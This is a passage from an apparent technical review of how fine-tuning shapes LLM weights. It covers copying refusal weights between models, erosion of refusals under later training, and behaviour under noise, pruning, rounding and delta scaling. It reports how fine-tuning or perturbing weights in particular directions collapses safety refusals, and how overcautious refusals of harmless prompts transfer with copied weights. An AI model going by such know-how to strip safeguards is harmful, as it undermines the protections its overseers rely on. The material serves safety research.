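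It is less clear that ordinary preference alignment works this way. The adapter achieved a low loss by making the models write badly. The 9B model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.73% to zero, while a public version of the same model with full SimPO training scored 77.78%. An adapter restricted to one layer may have exploited style much more than full training would.

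With new adapters trained so that they couldn't alter the style features, the 9B model's win rate recovered to 5.57%, and both models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods. This supports part of the researchers' explanation. Style changes caused some of the damage, but not all of it, since both models still wrote much worse than before.

The experiment also can't identify the weights involved, because the original model's weights never changed. If the adapter adds $\delta(x)$ to an activation $x$, its effect on the next matrix $W$ is

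$$W\big(x+\delta(x)\big)=\left(W+\frac{W\delta(x)\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x.$$

The part in brackets looks like a modified weight matrix, but it is different for every $x$, so it may not correspond to any fixed set of changed weights.

### Copying refusals into another model

The evidence about weights is more direct for refusals. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the subtraction of importance rankings described earlier, tied refusals in Llama-2-chat models to about 3% of the weights. Freezing those weights did not reliably preserve refusals under further training, so changes elsewhere in a network can evidently weaken a behaviour even if the weights most closely associated with it stay fixed.

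*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested whether particular weights are enough to make a model cautious by copying them from safety-trained models into less cautious ones. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained Llama model.

They kept only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. A count of 60 refusals out of 100 therefore means that the copied weights closed 60% of the gap on these prompts, not that the model would refuse 60% of all harmful requests. The largest test used 100 such requests for the DeepSeek pair:

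| Weights copied from RealSafe | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 |
| First half of the layers | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| MLP matrices in layers 8 to 11 | 13 |

Copying the MLP weights restored about seven and a half times as many refusals as copying the attention weights, but the MLP blocks in this model have about seven times as many weights. Per copied weight, the two restored about the same number of refusals. The same objection about unequal numbers of weights applied to Sun and colleagues' comparison of neurons and heads for instruction following.

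Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting with the less cautious model, they repeatedly added whichever block raised the number of refusals most. They ran this search on both pairs of models with three sets of prompts, and the first block added was layers 8 to 11 in all six searches. They conclude that refusals are concentrated around these layers.

However, the concentration looks mild. Layers 8 to 11 contain about 14% of the DeepSeek model's MLP weights and restored 13 of the 61 refusals, or about 21%. Layers 20 to 23 restored 11, and a difference of two prompts could easily be chance. The second half of the network also restored more refusals than the first half, which includes layers 8 to 11.

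The Llama results are weaker still. Copying layers 8 to 11 alone produced two, zero and one refusals on the three sets of 30 prompts. On the second set, every other block also scored zero, so the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. Ranking first in all six comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Copying more safety-trained weights didn't always increase refusals. In the larger test of the DeepSeek pair, copying six of the seven MLP blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the last block reduced the number to 61. That drop is small, but on one set of prompts the Llama model went from eight refusals to four when the researchers added a seventh block. The effect of a block therefore depends on which others have already been copied.

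Copying the weights also transferred unwanted refusals. The researchers collected 100 harmless prompts on which the safety-trained RealSafe model was overcautious. Copying all of RealSafe's MLP weights into the DeepSeek model made it refuse 33 of them, while copying only those in layers 8 to 11 made it refuse one. Some MLP weights may support both wanted and unwanted refusals, but the experiment is too coarse to show whether individual weights do.

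### What happens to refusals in later training

Fine-tuning a model for another task can remove its refusals, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that during ordinary fine-tuning, the activations associated with refusals drift in direction, their geometry becomes distorted, and updates for the new task increasingly interfere with them. The paper's training method is designed to preserve the structure of these activations. Models trained with it resisted harmful requests about as well as the originals and remained competitive on the new tasks.

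*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation. It argues that refusals are fragile but recoverable because harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism on the output side of the network. If so, the model could keep the weights that recognise a harmful request but lose the connection from recognition to refusal. This would resemble Jain and colleagues' finding that brief training can restore an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have erased.

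Protecting a mechanism's output may therefore work better than protecting a fixed list of weights. In the toy refusal model used earlier, training could reduce the refusal score by adding a new term, without changing the weights that originally produced it. Freezing those weights wouldn't prevent this, but penalizing changes to the score would.

### Equal changes, unequal refusals

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a case in which the size of the weight change did not explain how much later training weakened a model's refusals. They continued pretraining separate copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint on 500 million tokens each. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received text about safety, including harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them.

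Both copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data. After SFT, they refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate, 89.5% for the web copy and 88.2% for the safety copy. DPO reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy, averaged over three tests and three random seeds.

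For one seed, Lu and colleagues also measured how far DPO had moved each layer's weights, relative to the size of those weights after SFT. The average was 0.001667 in the web copy and 0.001668 in the safety copy, so a smaller change during DPO doesn't explain why the safety copy kept more refusals.

Two weight changes of equal size can have different effects because they point in different directions. The changes $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ both have length 5, but if refusals depend only on the second weight, $(5,0)$ doesn't affect them. Even identical changes can have different effects if one model starts closer to the point where it stops refusing. Suppose a model refuses when its score is above 4, and two models score 4.5 and 6 on the same request. Both refuse, so testing their answers doesn't reveal the difference. If DPO lowers both scores by 1, the first model complies and the second still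 refuses.

The researchers didn't establish which explanation is right. Activations moved by similar amounts in the two copies, and a probe based on a refusal direction didn't clearly separate them. Comparing the probability each copy gave to a refusal before DPO would test whether the safety copy started with a larger margin.

The same difference appeared with reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%), but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by only 6.1. The order of pretraining also mattered. When a model received both safety text and filtered web text before SFT, DPO reduced refusals by an average of about 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 points if it came first.

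The effect may be small in models with normal amounts of pretraining. The checkpoint had seen only 49 billion tokens, so the extra text was about 1% of its training. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount of text to a checkpoint trained on about four trillion tokens, the safety copy's advantage shrank to about half a point.

The safety copy of the early checkpoint also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety copy retained a broader tendency to refuse, which is different from being better at recognising harm.

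## Does fine-tuning make behaviour more or less sensitive to changes in the weights?

The effect of fine-tuning on sensitivity depends on the behaviour and the kind of weight change. A tuned model can withstand random noise several times the size of the total weight change from fine-tuning, but much smaller changes in particular directions can remove its refusals or weaken its preferences. It is harder to say whether the base model was more or less sensitive, because most available experiments test only one of the two models.

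### Sensitivity depends on the direction

*Sensitivity* here means the change in a behaviour per unit of weight change in a given direction. If $B$ measures the behaviour and $d$ is a direction of length 1, moving the weights a distance $\epsilon$ along $d$ gives

$$S_B(\theta,d)=\frac{B(\theta+\epsilon d)-B(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

In the toy refusal model, tuning makes the score on a harmful request in English sensitive to $a$ without changing $a$. The score is $ab$. The base model has $a=2$ and $b=0$, so changing $a$ has no effect. The tuned model has $a=2$ and $b=3$, so lowering $a$ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3.

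Measured sensitivity also depends on which output is measured. The tuned model refuses whenever its score is above 4, so $a$ can fall from 2 to 1.4 without changing the answer. A test that counts refusals would show no sensitivity over that range, even though the score itself is very sensitive to $a$.

Different ways of changing the weights also test different directions. Random noise spreads over all of them, so noise of total length $L$ across $n$ weights typically moves the model by only $L/\sqrt n$ along any one direction. With seven billion weights, noise of length 251 moves the model by about 0.003 along each. Moving along the delta puts the entire length into one direction. Removing a singular direction changes a matrix by exactly that direction's singular value, so removing a direction with a small singular value changes the matrix only slightly. Rounding to lower precision moves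 each weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring values.

### Random noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to all the weights of several tuned models. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores on general knowledge and mathematics did not change until the noise exceeded 0.0015 per weight, and the refusal score stayed perfect up to 0.001. They call the region where scores stay flat a *basin*. Beyond a certain noise level, every ability collapsed.

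Random noise of 0.0015 per weight moves this model a total distance of about 125, nearly five times the distance of 26 between the tuned model and its base. The noise did not change these scores, although moving the tuned model 26 straight toward the base would undo all the tuning.

Moving the weights in other directions did far more damage. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, even a short step along it ruined every ability. Fine-tuning on harmful requests had an intermediate effect. One such run moved the weights by just 0.071, and when they moved the weights further in the direction of this kind of training, refusals collapsed quickly while mathematics, code and general knowledge survived.

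The scores stay flat partly because answers are marked right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a test based on probabilities, performance changed smoothly with the noise. A tuned model that gives its answers higher probabilities could therefore keep a perfect score under more noise, even if the noise shifted its probabilities as much as it shifted the base model's.

Abilities acquired in later training weren't always more fragile than general knowledge. The basin for refusals was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in the Llama and Qwen models, but much narrower in Mistral. The basin for code was narrower than the one for general knowledge in both Llama and Qwen. Larger models also tolerated more noise, with the basin of Qwen2.5-32B nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model.

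Training can change how well a model tolerates noise in its weights. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights at every step. Adding noise of 0.02 per weight after pretraining raised this model's loss from 3.11 to 3.19, while the same noise raised the loss of a version pretrained without noise from 3.05 to 3.68. In a related comparison, the noise-trained model also forgot less during fine-tuning. Its loss on the kind of text used in pretraining rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while the ordinary model's rose from 2.94 to 3.49.

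These results don't show how instruction tuning itself affects noise tolerance. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports that training Gemma 2B on mathematics for longer, or on more distinct problems, made it no more resistant to injected noise, but this compares tuned models only with each other. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) describes agents trained with reinforcement learning as fragile, and reports that training collapsed when noise was added to the weights. It doesn't compare the agents with a base model, and a collapse during training doesn't show that a finished model is sensitive to weight changes.

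*Model Medicine* (2026) compares matched base and fine-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on a factual prompt whose answer is "Paris". The tuned versions failed under 8, 2 and 3 of 24 perturbations, respectively. In the pair where the base model was already confident, both versions failed three times. The paper concludes that the effect of tuning depends on how well the base model already handles the fact. This is plausible, but one prompt isn't enough to establish it, and counting failures doesn't measure sensitivity per unit of weight change.

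An average over random directions can also hide useful ones. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Gan and Isola's method, which adds random noise to a pretrained model many times and scores each noisy copy on a few examples of a task. Selecting copies by score can help only if some random changes improve performance on the task.

### Lower precision and pruning

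Rounding affects a delta much as DARE does, by dropping most of the changes and enlarging the rest, though DARE chooses which to drop at random. Suppose a 4-bit format stores a group of weights as multiples of 0.005, and tuning changed each weight by 0.0005. If the original weights lie at random positions between these multiples, about one change in ten crosses a rounding boundary. Each weight that crosses one moves by 0.005, ten times the original change. Rounding has therefore dropped 90% of the changes and multiplied the rest by 10, which preserves their average.

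In the DARE experiments, mathematical and coding ability survived much better than chat quality. Rounding might therefore harm a tuned model's chat behaviour more than its mathematics, even if it harms the base model's abilities very little. To test this, researchers could round both models in the same way and measure how much of the tuned model's advantage remains on each task.

Pruning does not enlarge the remaining values to make up for the deleted ones. Base and tuned weights are so similar that pruning by magnitude would delete mostly the same positions in both models. Deleting half of the weights would also delete the fine-tuning changes at those positions, so the tuned model would lose part of its tuning in addition to everything the base model lost.

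### Small and large singular values

In the BERT experiment described earlier, which used yes/no questions from BoolQ, Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest singular values did far more harm after fine-tuning than before it. Removing the largest tenth of the singular values reduced accuracy to close to chance in both cases.

This seems to show that fine-tuning makes behaviour more sensitive to small singular values, but only one of the two models was trained after the removal, which may have restored some of its performance. A cleaner test would remove the same directions from both models, with no further training, and measure performance on a task both can do, such as predicting masked words.

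Staats and colleagues use the result to reconcile two earlier findings. Researchers who fine-tuned a model before compressing it had found small singular values essential, while others had removed them without fine-tuning and seen performance improve. However, small singular values can also matter without task training, as they did in Pythia's MLP matrices. Staats and colleagues warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, but didn't test this on an aligned model.

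*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the largest changes at the other end of the spectrum. They fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on about 170,000 commonsense questions, including BoolQ's training set, and examined attention and MLP matrices from randomly chosen layers. The largest singular values grew, while the rest hardly changed. The top singular directions after tuning were nearly at right angles to the original ones, but the lower directions remained closely aligned with theirs.

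Both findings can be true because Si and colleagues measured which directions changed, while Staats and colleagues measured which ones the tuned model depends on. For example, fine-tuning might raise a matrix's larger singular value from 10 to 11 and leave its smaller one at 0.1. A later layer that used to ignore the smaller value's direction might now multiply the output along it by 50. Removing the smaller value would have had no effect before tuning but would now change the later layer's output by 5, so the model has become more sensitive to the smaller value even though tuning changed only the larger one.

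The result from Staats and colleagues therefore doesn't support their conclusion that fine-tuning works *mainly* through small singular values. Si and colleagues didn't remove the amplified directions, so they can't tell whether the new behaviour depends on them.

Their figures may also exaggerate how far the top directions turned, because they compared each direction before tuning with the direction of the same rank after tuning. Suppose a diagonal matrix has entries 10 and 9.9, and tuning raises the second to 10.1. The two directions swap ranks, so the old and new top directions are at right angles, even though only one entry changed, by 0.2. Comparing the top directions as a group would avoid this problem.

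### Scaling the delta

Moving between the base and tuned models is the most direct way to measure sensitivity along the delta. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, did this for 18 pairs of models by computing

$$\theta_\lambda=\theta_{\mathrm{base}}+\lambda\,\Delta\theta$$

for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. They tested each mixture on 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt (*few-shot* tasks). They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model compares open-ended answers with those of GPT-4.

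In all 18 pairs, the best few-shot score came from a mixture with less than the full delta. In 17 of them, the best mixture beat both the base and the tuned model. The table shows five examples.

| Model | Base few-shot score | Tuned few-shot score | Best few-shot score | Share of delta at best score | AlpacaEval win rate, compared with tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 25% | −16.6 points |
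| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 50% | −15.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 50% | −10.0 points |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 75% | −1.6 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.5% | −0.9 points |

In Llama-3 8B, applying the first half of the fine-tuning delta raises the few-shot score by 2.5 points. Applying the second half lowers that score by 3.6 points but raises the AlpacaEval win rate by 15.8 points. Comparing only the base and tuned models would show a loss of 1.1 few-shot points but would not show the gain in between.

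In many of the larger models, AlpacaEval performance levelled off well before the full fine-tuning delta was added to the base weights. With 62.5% of its delta, Llama-2 70B scored 5.9% higher on few-shot tasks than the fully tuned model, while its AlpacaEval win rate was no more than 1% lower in relative terms. Near the fully tuned weights, changing the fraction of the delta affected its chat answers much less than its few-shot answers.

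Some of the few-shot gain may come from format. İrsoy and colleagues note that tuned models tend to write longer, chattier answers, which are harder to grade automatically when a task needs a short one. Picking the best of nine mixtures on the same tests also slightly exaggerates the gains. But chance probably doesn't explain the result, because a mixture between the two models scored best so consistently.

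### The same update in both models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, come closest to testing both models with the same weight change. They first measured how far apart base and tuned weights are:

$$\frac{\sum|W_{\mathrm{base}}-W_{\mathrm{tuned}}|}{\sum|W_{\mathrm{base}}|+\sum|W_{\mathrm{tuned}}|}.$$

The result was 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and below 0.03 for the main models, though the paper's appendix gives a limit of 0.05 for a wider set of models. Because the denominator adds the two models together, 0.016 means the average change was about 3.2% of the average weight.

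Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on new data and added the resulting update to the tuned model. With 2,000 instruction examples, this raised the tuned Qwen3-4B's average score across 19 benchmarks from 68.0 to 69.4, while training the tuned model directly lowered it to 65.7. Direct training did slightly better for Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, although the paper claims consistent gains from adding the update.

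The update's length didn't need to be exact either. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the update raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 56.2 to 59.5. Scaling the update by factors from 0.7 to 1.5 kept the average between 59.1 and 59.9, but doubling it reduced the average to 57.9.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues allows a direct comparison of sensitivity. They trained the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B separately on medical reasoning, then added each update to both models. The table shows average accuracy on five medical tests.

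| Update added | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.54% | 32.20% |
| Learned on the base model | 30.09% | 34.90% |
| Learned on the tuned model | 29.24% | 31.35% |

The update learned on the base model raised the base model's score by 0.55 points and the tuned model's by 2.70. The update learned on the tuned model lowered the base model's score by 0.30 points and the tuned model's by 0.85. Both updates affected the tuned model more, so tuning may have made medical accuracy more sensitive to weight changes in these directions.

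The evidence is weak, though, because both models scored close to chance on several tests and most of the differences are small enough to be noise. The base model may also have learned as much as the tuned one but been worse at answering in the required format. Repeating the experiment on a larger model with several random seeds would be worthwhile.

Wu and colleagues also compared the gradients of the base and tuned Qwen3-8B models at the start of LoRA training. On the same data, the tuned model's loss was 22.6% higher and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. The size of the gradient measures how fast the loss changes in the steepest direction, so the tuned model's loss was initially more sensitive to small changes in the adapter weights. This may simply be because the data suited the tuned model less well. By the end of training, the two gradients were about the same size.

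### Curvature before and after alignment

Two accounts of how harmless fine-tuning removes refusals disagree about curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that alignment depends on a few directions with sharp curvature. Further training may avoid these directions at first but then bend towards them, so the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

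*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that alignment greatly reduces curvature. The researchers measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information, which describes the most sensitive direction, on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. Alignment reduced this value roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix, compared with 1.2-fold for a model trained and tested on science questions. After such fine-tuning, up to 85.7% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%.

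The hundredfold drop may say more about fit than about sensitivity. The paper uses the empirical Fisher, which shrinks as a model comes to predict the target answers well. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and $p$ is the probability that it refuses. With respect to the difference between the scores for refusing and complying, the two versions of Fisher information are

$$F_{\mathrm{empirical}}=(1-p)^2,\qquad F_{\mathrm{true}}=p(1-p).$$

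If alignment raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.91, the empirical value falls a hundredfold, from 0.81 to 0.0081, while the true value falls only from 0.09 to 0.082. If fine-tuning then lowers $p$ to 0.7, the empirical value rises about elevenfold and the true value about 2.6-fold.

Fit can't fully explain the changes in curvature, since a change in $p$ alone would affect all layers equally. In the experiment, curvature rose in the last layers but kept falling in the middle ones, so something specific to the last layers probably changed too. Recomputing the Fisher information with answers drawn from each model's own predictions would show how much of the flattening remains.

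### Brittle preferences

Preference training can leave some comparisons much easier to disturb than others. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, measured how far a small weight change reduces a model's preference for the better of two answers. Their margin $M_i$ for pair $i$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. They calculate

$$\Gamma_i=M_i(\theta)-M_i(\theta-\rho v),$$

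where $v$ is the direction of length 1 that most increases the average margin of a batch. Moving against $v$ therefore reduces the average margin as quickly as possible. Dividing $\Gamma_i$ by the distance $\rho$ gives the pair's sensitivity in this direction. The researchers set $\rho$ to 0.05, a tiny distance beside the 26 that separates Qwen2.5-7B from its base model.

Cho and colleagues' training method gives less influence to pairs with a large $\Gamma_i$. To see whether these pairs tended to be mislabelled, they swapped the labels in a random 20% of pairs. At the end of training, 30.1% of the pairs in the least influential fifth were ones with swapped labels, compared with 16.9% in the most influential fifth. Swapped labels were more common among brittle pairs, but about 70% of those pairs still had their original labels.

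The brittleness doesn't seem to come only from the final matrix, which produces the token scores. When Cho and colleagues trained Llama 3 with their method, the model had a win rate of 20.7% if they perturbed only that matrix and 23.7% if they perturbed all the weights. The largest curvature in the final matrix after training was 149.6 with DPO, 158.8 with SimPO and 145.1 with their method. Without a figure for the model before preference training, we can't tell whether any of these methods made it more or less sensitive.

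### A matched experiment

A fuller test would start with a base model and its checkpoints after SFT, preference alignment and RLVR. The researchers would choose questions that every version answers correctly, give each version the same plain-text prompts with worked examples, and record both its answer and the probability of the correct answer. They would then add identical noise to every version, using several noise sizes and random seeds. They could also remove the same singular directions from each version, prune the same weights, and round all the versions to the same set of values.

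Recording both the accuracy of a tuned model's answers and the shift in their probabilities would help explain why it keeps answering correctly under more noise in its weights. If its probabilities also move less than the base model's, tuning has made it less sensitive. If they move just as much, they only started further from the point where the answer changes. For behaviours that the base model lacks, such as reliable refusals, researchers could instead check whether the same noise disturbs them more than it disturbs abilities that the tuned model inherited.
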